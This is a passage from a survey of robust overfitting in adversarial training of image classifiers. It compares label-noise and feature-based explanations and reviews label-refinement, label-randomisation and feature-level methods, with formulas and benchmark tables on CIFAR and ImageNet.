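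The theorem shows that label noise isn't necessary for robust overfitting, but the model is artificial. It has only two layers, and Lee and Chung designed it so that it can't detect v. The theorem also requires the number of input values to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of training images. A simulation with 200 images and 100 values per patch fell far short of that requirement, but robust training accuracy still reached 100% while robust test accuracy collapsed.

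### Shuffling the labels of hard images

Lee and Chung's most informative experiment for the label-noise account used real photographs. They shuffled the labels of only the unlearnable CIFAR-10 images and trained a ResNet-18 with PGD. The network eventually fitted nearly all the shuffled labels, and its robust test accuracy rose and then declined just as it had with the original labels. When they instead shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images, robust test accuracy was much worse.

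If the original labels of the 5,217 images were right, shuffling made about 4,700 of them wrong, or 9% of the training set, assuming the ten classes are about equally common among these images. An account that equates label noise with the share of wrong labels predicts that this would make overfitting noticeably worse. The result suggests that the network gains nothing from these labels even when they are correct, and that fitting them does as much harm as fitting wrong ones.

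The label-noise account could still hold if attacks had already made these particular images unrecognisable. Their inherited labels would then be close to random before the shuffling, and more shuffling would change little. This remains possible, because about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images became invalid under attack in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, and the unlearnable images are about 10% of the training set. Asking people to classify attacked versions of the 5,217 images would show whether they are still recognisable. If most people still named the original class, wrong labels could not explain why these images cause overfitting.

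### Features that classes share

Wei and colleagues argue that robustness declines because the network stops using features shared between classes. Wheels, for example, help a network tell cars and trucks from the eight other classes in CIFAR-10, but they also raise the score for "truck" when the picture shows a car. Early in adversarial training, such shared features lower the loss. Once the loss is small, the extra score for "truck" makes it harder to reduce the loss further, because the label assigns probability 1 to "car". The network then relies more on features of a single class and loses some of its robustness.

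To measure this, they recorded how much each of the network's final features contributes to the score of the correct class, and averaged these contributions over attacked test images of that class. If A_i is the resulting list for class i, the overlap between classes is

$$\mathrm{CAS}=\sum_{i\neq j}\max\left(\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\lVert A_i\rVert_2\,\lVert A_j\rVert_2},\,0\right).$$

A higher value means the network shares more features between classes. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the value rose until epoch 108, when the network was most robust, and was much lower at epoch 200. Networks also lost more shared features between the best and last epochs at larger perturbation budgets.

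These measurements show that shared features decline alongside robust overfitting, but not that the decline causes it. The network might drop shared features because it has started memorising individual images, and Wei and colleagues expect memorisation to contribute to the overfitting. Their explanation also overlaps with the label-noise account, because in both, overly certain labels harm training. For Wei and colleagues, however, such a label can do harm even when the picture is certainly a car, because training on it reduces the network's use of wheels.

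### Easy images and the learning rate

Yu and colleagues (2022) attribute the decline to adversarial examples with a small loss, which the network already fits easily, whereas Lee and Chung attribute it to the hardest images. The two ideas may be compatible, because by the end of training the network has fitted the hard images too, so their loss is also small.

Wang and colleagues (2023) suggest that a drop in the learning rate upsets the balance between attacker and network. This would explain why the decline that Rice and colleagues observed began soon after the first drop. But Rice and colleagues also found overfitting with smoother schedules, and Dong and colleagues found it with a fixed learning rate. The decline can therefore happen without a sudden drop, though a drop may affect when it starts and how fast it is. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists other explanations, including some based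 on training stability and on the complexity of the function a robust classifier has to represent.

The artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues would allow a more direct comparison, because the experimenter can recalculate the correct class after every attack. The experimenter could adversarially train two networks on the same small dataset, one with labels inherited from the original images and the other with recalculated labels. If only the first overfitted, label noise would be the cause in that task. If both overfitted equally, the cause would have to be something correct labels don't remove, such as the memorisation of hard images.

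## Which labels should adversarial examples be given?

If overconfident labels cause robust overfitting, a trainer could prevent it by replacing the inherited labels. Having people relabel the images isn't practical, because the attack produces new ones for every batch. Most of the methods below take the new labels from a network's predictions, and one adds random mistakes to the inherited labels. These methods prevent most of the late decline in robustness, but it is less clear that they do so by making the labels more accurate.

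### Labels from a robust teacher

Dong and colleagues first train a network adversarially in the usual way. This network, the teacher, then supplies labels for a new network with the same architecture. For an adversarial example x′, the teacher computes a score z_j for each class j, and a temperature T controls how the scores become probabilities:

$$f(x';T)_j=\frac{\exp(z_j/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)} .$$

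At T = 1 these are the teacher's ordinary probabilities, and a higher T makes them more even. The trainer then blends them with the one-hot label, which gives the inherited class a probability of 1 and is written here as **1**_y:

$$\tilde y=\lambda\, f(x';T)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf 1_y .$$

Suppose there are three classes, and the teacher gives a perturbed image of a dog scores of 3 for "dog", 1.5 for "cat" and 0 for "frog". With T = 1.5 and λ = 0.8, close to the values Dong and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the label changes as follows.

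| Label | Dog | Cat | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher, T = 1 | 0.786 | 0.175 | 0.039 |
| Teacher, T = 1.5 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Blended, λ = 0.8 | 0.732 | 0.196 | 0.072 |

The new network trains on the perturbed image with the blended label as its target. If the teacher had classified the dog as a cat, with the scores for those two classes swapped, the blended label would be 0.396 dog and 0.532 cat. The new network would learn to score "cat" above "dog", even if people still see a dog.

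This suggests another reason the method might work. Lee and Chung attributed robust overfitting to the network memorising images that are too hard for it. A teacher that hasn't memorised these images gives them labels that favour other classes, which the new network can fit with less memorisation. This would reduce overfitting even if every inherited label were right.

Dong and colleagues support the method with two theorems. They prove that if the teacher classifies an image correctly, some T brings the teacher's probabilities at least as close to the true ones as before, and that some λ does the same for images the teacher misclassifies. Neither theorem guarantees an improvement, because T = 1 and λ = 1 satisfy them while leaving the probabilities unchanged. More usefully, the proof about T shows that if the clean label is certain and the teacher picks the most probable class, some T makes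 the teacher's label at least as accurate as the inherited one. But finding that T for a given image requires knowing the true probability.

### Choosing the temperature and the blend

In practice, Dong and colleagues choose one T and one λ for the whole dataset. They attack a set of held-out validation images and look for the values that give the lowest average loss:

$$T,\lambda=\arg\min_{T,\lambda}\;-\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\log\big[\lambda f(x';T)+(1-\lambda)f_s(x';T)\big]_{y'} .$$

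Here y′ is the validation image's label, and f_s is a robust network trained long enough to overfit. The network's predictions replace the one-hot label because, if the formula used the validation label itself, λ = 0 would give a loss of zero and the search would always return the inherited label.

This loss is lowest when the predictions match the distribution the labels come from, which Dong and colleagues take to be the true label distribution. But they build the validation set by attacking clean images and describe no relabelling, so y′ is also an inherited label. In the symmetric example, the loss would therefore favour a probability of 1 for "dog" over the correct 0.9.

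The search still yields a T above 1, probably because the networks misclassify many attacked validation images and a less confident mistake has a smaller loss. The temperature therefore reflects how overconfident the networks are on new images rather than how much an attack changes what an image shows.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether one setting could suit most images. They blended each CIFAR-10 image with an image from another class and treated the proportions of the blend as the true probabilities. For correctly classified images, the best T was mostly between 0.5 and 1.5. Values below 1 make a prediction more confident and values above 1 make it less confident, so some images needed the opposite correction from others. For misclassified images, the best λ was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. They acknowledge that their method improves the probabilities only over the dataset as a whole,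 not for each image.

### What the new labels gain

The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The gap is the difference between the best and last epochs, in percentage points. "Fixed" means self-distillation with T = 2 and λ = 0.5, and "chosen" means values found by the validation search.

| Dataset | Labels | Best | Last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
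| CIFAR-10 | Inherited | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Teacher, fixed | 48.76% | 46.33% | 2.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | Teacher, chosen (T = 1.47, λ = 0.80) | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | Inherited | 24.79% | 19.75% | 5.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | Teacher, fixed | 25.77% | 23.58% | 2.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | Teacher, chosen (T = 1.53, λ = 0.83) | 26.36% | 26.24% | 0.12 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Inherited | 17.20% | 15.40% | 1.80 |
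| Tiny-ImageNet | Teacher, fixed | 17.86% | 17.18% | 0.68 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Teacher, chosen (T = 1.23, λ = 0.85) | 18.29% | 18.39% | −0.10 |

The method almost eliminates the gap. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at the last epoch rises by 7.38 points, but early stopping with the inherited labels would recover 5.93 of them. The gain over early stopping is 1.70 points. This matters because Rice and colleagues found that only extra unlabelled data could improve on early stopping, and it did not do so reliably. Standard accuracy at the best epoch also rises, from 82.67% to 84.26%.

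The gain depends on the training method. The best robust accuracy rose from 52.29% to 54.17% with the larger WRN-34-10, but only from 48.50% to 48.75% with TRADES, which already compares the network's predictions on clean and perturbed images. With TRADES, the gap still fell from 2.97 points to 0.36.

### Smoothing outputs and weights

The fixed setting comes from a 2021 paper by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, which used self-distillation to smooth a network's outputs and stochastic weight averaging to smooth its weights. Weight averaging combines the weights from many points in training into one network. According to *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022), Chen and colleagues suspected that networks overfit the adversarial examples from early in training and then adapt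 poorly to later ones, an explanation that doesn't involve wrong labels.

Their full method also uses a second teacher, trained without attacks. When Dong and colleagues reran it on CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy was 49.98% and the final was 49.89%. Choosing T and λ with Dong and colleagues' own method changed these figures only to 50.03% and 50.05%. On SVHN, it raised the best accuracy from 47.88% to 50.58% and the final from 46.46% to 50.09%. It also helped on CIFAR-10 when they changed the weight-averaging settings, reducing the gap between best and final accuracy from about one point with fixed values to about 0.1.

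### Labels from the network's own history

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Soften to Defend*, avoid training a separate teacher. Their method, self-guided label refinement, keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each image and blends it with the one-hot label:

$$\tilde p_t=\alpha\,\tilde p_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\big[\beta f(x;w_t)+(1-\beta)f(x';w_t)\big],\qquad \tilde y_t=r\,\tilde p_t+(1-r)\,\mathbf 1_y .$$

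Here w_t is the current weights, α sets how slowly the average changes, β is the share taken from the prediction on the unperturbed image, and r sets how much of the label comes from predictions. They use an average because the network becomes more confident in its wrong answers as training continues, so its earlier predictions are better calibrated.

Yu and colleagues compared several remedies on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and AutoAttack. Uniform smoothing takes some probability from the assigned class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. Temporal ensembling, which Dong, Xu and colleagues proposed as a remedy for memorisation, penalises predictions that differ from their running average. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) trains the network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, without changing the labels.

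| Method | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, inherited labels | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| Uniform smoothing, r = 0.2 | 48.4% | 44.6% |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 49.3% | 49.4% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| AWP | 50.6% | 49.9% |
| Self-guided refinement | 51.2% | 50.2% |

On CIFAR-100, self-guided refinement raised robust accuracy from 22.7% to 27.5% at the best checkpoint and from 18.1% to 26.7% at the last. These gains are larger than those Dong and colleagues reported, but the experiments differed. Differences of less than a point mean little here, since Dong and colleagues measured 49.98% for distillation with weight averaging and Yu and colleagues reported 49.3% for the same method.

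AWP is the most informative comparison for the label-noise account because it almost eliminates the late decline while keeping every inherited label. Preventing overfitting is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a method has corrected the labels. Wrong labels could still cause the overfitting, since AWP might work by making them harder to memorise.

Self-guided refinement also fits the label-noise account imperfectly, because its labels include predictions on the unperturbed image. These have no obvious role if the aim is to match the true label distribution of the perturbed image. Yu and colleagues include them to balance accuracy and robustness. They also prove that soft labels can reduce how much a network memorises about its labels, but they prove this for labels blended with a uniform distribution, so the result supports uniform smoothing as much as their more informative labels.

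In another experiment, they gave random labels to 40% of CIFAR-10. A network trained on the resulting labels without refinement eventually fitted almost all of them. With self-guided refinement, training accuracy stayed below the share of labels left untouched, which suggests the network had not memorised the random ones. The method can therefore resist labels known to be wrong, but this doesn't show that inherited labels are wrong.

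Its benefit depends on using the predictions sparingly. At T = 1, robust accuracy was 43.7% without predictions, 54.9% when they made up 20% of the label, and 48.3% when they made up 80%. Standard accuracy fell from 83.5% with 20% predictions to 69.1% with 80%. Dong and colleagues could take 80% of each label from predictions, perhaps because their teacher had already finished training.

### Overconfident labels and mistaken ones

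Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, observe that robust networks tend to give smoother and better calibrated probabilities. They attribute robust overfitting to overconfident one-hot labels.

A method designed for annotators' mistakes may not suit labels that are merely overconfident. *Efficient Adaptive Label Refinement for Label Noise Learning* (2025) describes one such method and tests it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with artificial label noise and on three datasets with real mistakes. The method first replaces each label with a soft one based on the network's predictions. It then adds a loss term that gradually pushes confident soft labels back towards certainty, so that the network learns fully from images whose labels seem right.

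Moving the label from 0.9 back towards 1 makes sense for an unperturbed photograph that plainly shows a dog. But for the perturbed dog image in the symmetric example, 0.9 is the correct probability, so the same step would bring back the error that Dong and colleagues want to remove. Adapting the method to adversarial training would require a way to tell these two cases apart.

### Adding wrong labels on purpose

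*NoiLin* takes the opposite approach and adds wrong labels to the training set. At the start of each epoch of adversarial training, the trainer picks a share η of the images at random and changes their labels to other random classes for that epoch. With PGD training, η starts at 5%. Whenever robust accuracy on 1,000 held-out images starts to fall, judged over a ten-epoch window, η increases by a tenth of its current value, up to 60%.

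The researchers tested wrong labels separately in the attack and in the training step. Suppose an image of a dog is labeled "cat" during the attack only. PGD raises the loss for "cat", which pushes the image away from cats and often deeper into the region that the network already classifies as "dog". The result is much like an unperturbed image, so standard accuracy rises and robust accuracy falls. When the attack uses the correct label and only the training step uses the wrong one, overfitting decreases. The final method uses the same wrong label for both, which has a similar effect.

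On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the method raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack only from 48.09% to 48.74% at the best epoch, but from 43.30% to 47.93% at the last epoch. With the larger WRN-32-10, robust accuracy rose from 51.06% to 52.50% at the best epoch and from 45.29% to 50.62% at the last, while standard accuracy at the best epoch fell from 87.00% to 85.92%. Combining the method with TRADES and AWP on a WRN-34-10 raised standard accuracy from 84.48% to 86.69% and left the best robust accuracy almost unchanged (55.88% to 56.12%).

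These results rule out the simplest version of the label-noise account, in which more wrong labels always mean more overfitting. They are compatible with a version that distinguishes fixed from changing errors, because a network can memorise a wrong label that stays the same for a hundred epochs but not one that keeps changing at random. The method also improved robustness when the training set already contained fixed wrong labels, at rates of up to 50%.

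The results also don't show that inherited labels need correcting, because a random change contains no information about what a perturbed image shows. The changes average out to uniform smoothing, so the researchers also tried smoothing the labels directly, on the same schedule as η, in both the attack and the training step. The best robust accuracy was 48.68%, almost the same as with random changes, but it fell to 45.23% by the end of training. Softer labels alone therefore don't explain the method's effect on overfitting. The researchers suggest that labels that change make the training data more varied, but they say they can't fully explain why the method works.

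Changing the labels can also make a network look more robust than it is. In one variant, wrong labels always came from a neighbouring class instead of a random one. At the last epoch, robust accuracy was 56.27% under the C&W attack but 46.59% under AutoAttack. Training had left the network's class scores close together, which weakened the gradients that C&W relies on.

### Separating correction from smoothing

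A stricter control would keep each label's softness but remove its information about the other classes. In the three-class example, the teacher's label of 0.732 dog, 0.196 cat and 0.072 frog would become 0.732 dog, 0.072 cat and 0.196 frog. With ten classes, the experimenter would shuffle each image's nine smaller probabilities once and then keep them fixed. If a network trained on the shuffled labels overfitted just as little, the teacher's information about which other class an image resembles would not explain the improvement.

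The experimenter could also give each dog image the teacher's label for a different dog image. These labels would still show that dogs resemble cats more than frogs and would be as soft on average, but the softest labels would no longer go to the images that were hardest for the teacher. If overfitting returned, the benefit must have come from softening the labels of particular images, whether those are ambiguous or just hard for the network.

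The comparisons in Yu and colleagues and *NoiLin* test a less specific claim. Yu and colleagues compare their labels with uniform smoothing at one fixed level. Their own labels vary in softness from image to image and change during training. Any of these differences could explain why robust accuracy at the last epoch was 50.2% with their labels and 44.6% with uniform smoothing. In *NoiLin*, the smoothed labels match the random ones in average softness, but neither kind contains information about the individual image.

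The blended images that Dong and colleagues made would allow a more direct test, because their class proportions are known. For an image that is 70% dog and 30% cat, one network would train on the label 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat, and another on 0.7 dog and 0.3 frog. If only the second network overfitted, the inaccurate labels would be the cause. A positive result would still need repeating on adversarial examples, because blending two photographs differs from attacking one.

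## How does the feature account say a robust model should be trained?

Under the feature account, inherited labels are useful and the trainer should keep them, whereas methods that change labels are based on the assumption that inherited labels are harmful. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to prevent a classifier from relying on non-robust features.

### One reliable value and ten thousand weak ones

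Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built an artificial task simple enough to calculate the effect exactly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input consists of one fairly reliable value and d weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p,\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p,\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

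Each weak value follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. If p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, the sign of x₁ gives the right label 95% of the time, and the sign of a single weak value only 51.6% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak values has a mean of 0.04y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.997% of the time.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.08 can move every weak value by 0.08 against the label. The average of the weak values then centres on −0.04y, and its sign matches the label only 0.003% of the time. The attacker can also lower x₁ from 1 to 0.92 but can't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only x₁ scores 95% with or without an attack.

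No other classifier can avoid the trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the budget is at least 2η, any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With p = 0.95, the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%.

The proof relies on inputs where x₁ indicates −1 and the weak values indicate +1. Without an attack, these inputs come from the 5% of positive examples whose x₁ is wrong. If the attacker shifts the weak values and leaves x₁ alone, the same inputs come from the 95% of negative examples whose x₁ is right. The classifier can't distinguish the two groups, so it has to give them the same answer. If it answers +1, it is right on the first group but wrong on the second, which is 19 times as common.

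Adversarial training resolves this in favour of x₁. Tsipras and colleagues use a linear classifier with weights w and the hinge loss, which penalises any example whose score for the correct class is below 1. Under the strongest attack, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\;1-y\,w^{\top}x+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2,$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values and λ sets the penalty on large weights. One unit of weight on a weak value adds 0.04 to the average score for the correct class, but lets the attacker subtract 0.08. One unit on x₁ adds 0.9 and also lets the attacker subtract 0.08. The minimum therefore puts no weight on the weak values, and the resulting classifier has a standard and robust accuracy of 95%. Minimising the ordinary loss gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy.

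### What correcting the labels would do here

The distribution is known, so anyone can calculate P(Y|x) for an attacked input. For a positive example with x₁ = 1 whose weak values average −0.04 after the attack, the weak values favour the label −1 by about 80 trillion to one, while x₁ favours +1 by 19 to one. If the data distribution sets the true label, the label +1 inherited from the original example is almost certainly wrong.

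Yet the classifier becomes robust because it trains on these inherited labels. If the trainer replaced them with the most probable labels under P(Y|x), the weak values would predict the labels again, and training would favour the fragile classifier. So if everything predictive in the input determines the true label, correcting the labels can defeat the purpose of adversarial training. This objection doesn't apply if human judgment determines the true label, because then a label needs correcting only when people also see a change.

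### The accuracy cost on real images

Tsipras and colleagues measured the cost on CIFAR-10, training a separate network for each budget. The ordinary network had a standard accuracy of 92.20%.

| L∞ budget | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
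| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

On MNIST, adversarial training with L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 lowered standard accuracy by about two points. With few training images, it instead improved standard accuracy, especially on MNIST, probably because the perturbed images acted as extra data. This benefit shrank as the training set grew and eventually became a loss. The result agrees with the artificial task, where the loss of accuracy remains even with unlimited data.

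They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave some weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, without using any attacks during training. Adding less correlated pixels raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness, as the feature account predicts.

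But the theorem doesn't show that the 12.6-point loss on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is unavoidable. No classifier can be both accurate and robust on the artificial task, because the task's only robust feature disagrees with the label 5% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a classifier could be both, because photographs of different classes are far enough apart. Ilyas and colleagues describe another artificial distribution where a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but only robust training finds one. Ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile boundary. Some of the loss on CIFAR-10 may also come from the labels, since Dong and colleagues recovered about 1.6 points of standard accuracy with self-distillation.

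### Learning the shape of two clouds

In the first task, adversarial training discards weak values entirely. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a smoother case, in which it gradually reduces the influence of fragile directions. Each class is a Gaussian cloud:

$$y\in\{-1,+1\},\qquad x\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_*,\,\Sigma_*).$$

The mean μ\* is the centre of the positive class, and the covariance matrix Σ\* describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The learner estimates both by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the data most probable. It then predicts the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Dividing by the variance gives more influence to directions where the points spread little. In those directions even a small difference between the class means is informative, but a small perturbation can erase it.

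Theorem 1 calculates how much an attack raises the ordinary learner's loss. The attacker pays a penalty for larger perturbations, set by a constant C that is at least 1 divided by the smallest variance. The increase is

$$\mathcal L_{adv}-\mathcal L=\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\,\Sigma_*-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d,$$

where I is the identity matrix, tr adds up the diagonal entries and d is the number of dimensions. For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when every direction has the same variance. Vulnerability here comes from a mismatch between the L2 norm, which treats all directions alike, and the data's own scale, which doesn't.

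For example, let the data have two independent directions with variances of 1 and 0.01, and means of 2 and 0.2 for the positive class. Both means are two standard deviations from zero, so the directions are equally useful. With C = 200, the attack raises the loss by 3.01. If the same total variance were split equally between the two directions, the increase would be only 0.04.

Theorem 2 describes what a robust learner estimates instead. It still learns the true mean, but for budgets below some limit ε₀ its covariance is

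$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma_*+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_*+\tfrac14\Sigma_*^2}.$$

Here λ falls as the attacker's budget grows. If s is the average squared length of the perturbation, the theorem bounds λ between constant multiples of (1 + √s)/(√s + s^{3/2}) and (1 + √s)/√s. As λ falls, the term I/λ adds more variance, equally in every direction, which matters most in the directions where the data vary least.

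In the two-dimensional example, setting s = ε² determines λ, and the formula holds at every budget in the table below. The last two columns give the resulting linear classifier's accuracy on unmodified data and under an L2 attack of size 0.5.

| Training budget ε | λ | Learned variances | Ratio | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1.00 and 0.010 | 100 | 99.8% | 23% |
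| 0.1 | 51 | 1.04 and 0.039 | 26 | 99.3% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 18 | 1.11 and 0.086 | 13 | 98.7% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.46 and 0.307 | 4.8 | 98.2% | 94% |

As ε grows, the learned covariance gets closer to a multiple of the identity matrix, which would have a ratio of 1, so the classifier relies less on the narrow direction. Its standard accuracy falls by 1.6 points, and its robust accuracy rises by about 70 points.

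Ilyas and colleagues conclude that robust training imposes a prior, a preference for features whose scale matches the attacker's norm. The choice of norm and perturbation budget therefore determines which useful features the classifier may keep. Their theoretical model is only a rough guide to real classifiers, though, because its attacker makes each point less probable under its own class by pushing it away from that class's mean, even when this also moves it further from the other class. The analysis also limits the average squared length of the perturbations rather than the length of each one, a difference that disappears only in high dimensions.

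### Training rounds that never settle

Both analyses describe the minimum of the adversarial loss, but a training procedure may not reach it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) treats training as a game between an attacker and a trainer. The attacker finds the worst perturbations for the current linear classifier, the trainer finds the best classifier for those perturbed examples, and the two steps repeat. The hinge loss and weight penalty are the same as before. The features are independent given the label, and a feature counts as non-robust if its class means are no further from zero than the perturbation budget.

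Suppose a weak value averages 0.04 for the positive class and −0.04 for the negative class, and the budget is 0.1. The first classifier gives it a positive weight. The attacker lowers it by 0.1 for positive examples, so their average becomes −0.06, and the next classifier gives it a negative weight. Now the attacker raises the value instead, the positive average becomes 0.14, and the weight turns positive again. The size of each change in the weights satisfies

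$$\lVert w^{(t+1)}-w^{(t)}\rVert_2^2\ \ge\sum_{|\mu_i|<\varepsilon}\big(w_i^{(t)}\big)^2,$$

where μ_i is the mean of feature i for the positive class. As long as the non-robust features keep some weight, the classifier keeps changing. Balcan and colleagues prove that this can continue forever if there are enough non-robust features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

The game still has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone. At equilibrium, the attacker lowers the weak value by only 0.04 for positive examples and raises it by 0.04 for negative ones, so it averages zero for both classes. The value no longer helps the trainer, whose best response is to give it no weight. The attacker can't gain by moving it further, because a value with no weight doesn't affect the loss. Every equilibrium of the game has the same classifier, which ignores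 all the non-robust features.

In an experiment on artificial data, Balcan and colleagues found that the alternating procedure produced a classifier with perfect standard accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial loss directly, with the formula for the worst attack substituted into it, produced a robust classifier. In a two-digit MNIST task, the two methods were about equally robust when the alternating procedure took one gradient step per attack, but the alternating procedure became much less robust with more steps.

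Danskin's theorem, which Ilyas and colleagues use in their proofs, helps explain this. If the loss is convex in the weights, its gradient at the current worst perturbation is also a subgradient (a generalised gradient) of the worst-case loss. One small step using that gradient therefore works on minimising the worst-case loss, but many steps on the same perturbed examples solve a different problem, in which the attacker can't respond to the new weights.

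Adversarial training of deep networks normally takes one training step per attack, so it is closer to the favourable case. The practical lesson is to regenerate attacks often and not train to completion on old ones. Neither result guarantees that a deep network will converge, because its loss isn't convex and PGD may miss the worst perturbation.

### Methods that act on features

The most direct approach is to remove fragile features from the images before training. Ilyas and colleagues did this with their robustified dataset, but building it requires a network that is already robust, and a network trained on it is much less robust than the original. The dataset is therefore more useful as evidence about features than as a training method.

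Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, change the attack instead. They argue that an ordinary attack may disturb only some of the fragile features. If an attack changes a digit's colour but leaves its size alone, and both correlate with the label, the network can go on using size. Their attack tries to disturb as many such features as possible by solving

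$$\max_{x'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(C(x)\,\Vert\,C(x')\big)+\beta\,\ell_{con}(z',z),\qquad \ell_{con}(z',z)=-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{p\in N}\log\frac{e^{s(z',z_p)}}{\sum_n e^{s(z',z_n)}} .$$

The first term measures how much the perturbation changes the network's output probabilities, C. In the second term, z and z′ are the network's internal representations of the original and perturbed images, and s measures similarity. N is the set of images that the network currently puts in the same class as x, and the sum over n covers the whole dataset. Raising this term moves the perturbed image's representation away from that entire class. The trainer then adjusts the network to lower both terms, along with the usual loss on unperturbed images.

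The perturbed images don't need labels, because the network's prediction for the original image serves as the target. Zhang and colleagues can therefore use mostly unlabelled data. For CIFAR-10, they use 4,000 labelled and 46,000 unlabelled images. They report better results than existing methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class version of ImageNet with small images.

If β is too small, some fragile features survive, and if it is too large, the attack damages robust ones too. β is chosen to maximise the harmonic mean of standard and robust accuracy on validation data. The theory behind the method assumes that robust features stay fixed under attack, whereas the 2019 definition allows them to weaken. A better score wouldn't by itself show that the attack had disturbed more features, because unlabelled data alone can improve robustness. Setting β to zero while keeping the data the same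 would isolate the effect of the new term.

In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train the network on unperturbed images for some epochs before switching to adversarial training. They report equal or better robustness, higher standard accuracy and an 8–25% reduction in training computation. With ten-step PGD, an adversarial epoch needs about eleven rounds of gradient computation per batch, compared with one in an ordinary epoch, so replacing about a quarter of the adversarial epochs with ordinary ones would save almost a quarter of the computation.

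The feature account has more trouble explaining the better accuracy, because starting with ordinary training teaches the network the fragile features that adversarial training must later suppress. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first phase produces a stable representation that is easier to make robust. Their theoretical argument bounds the final adversarial risk, the expected loss under attack, by the average risk over all rounds of training. But the early rounds use unperturbed images, which are easier, so the average may well be lower than the final risk. The experiments support the method better than the bound does. In the linear task of Tsipras and colleagues, the starting point wouldn't change the minimum, so starting with ordinary training could only help by making training faster.

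### What extra data and larger networks add

Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with synthetic images, 17.6 points above the best result from *NoiLin*. The networks and training procedures also differed, so the gap can't be credited to data alone. But the gap is about ten times what Dong and colleagues gained over early stopping by changing labels.

Neither account predicts a gain of this size. The feature account implies that robust training needs more data, but in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, more examples could only bring robust accuracy closer to 95%. On the label-noise account, synthetic images would still keep their original labels after an attack, and a larger dataset would contain more wrong labels. A larger dataset might also make each wrong label harder to memorise, but the account gives no estimate of how much that would help.

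## Should a model be trained on clean and adversarial images together?

An obvious way to limit the standard accuracy lost in adversarial training is to train on the clean images as well as the attacked ones. That idea is older than the practice of leaving the clean images out. The loss in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* already combined the two:

$$\alpha\,L(\theta,x,y)+(1-\alpha)\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

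Here α, the clean share, is the weight given to the clean image, and both images have the same label. The researchers set α to 0.5 as a first guess and tried no other value. They found each δ by running a one-step attack against the network's current weights. On MNIST, a small dataset, mixing reduced the network's error on clean digits from 1.14% to about 0.78% and its error on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mixing worked much less well on ImageNet.

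### Batch normalisation and the cost of mixing

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with α = 0.5. They used a targeted L∞ attack with a budget of 16/255, taking 30 steps in training and 2,000 in testing. The network classified 20.9% of the attacked test images correctly. When they left out the clean images in training and changed nothing else, this accuracy rose to 39.2%.

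They suspected batch normalisation, a component of most convolutional networks. A batch normalisation layer takes the values x of one internal feature across a batch of images and rescales them:

$$x_{\mathrm{new}}=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta .$$

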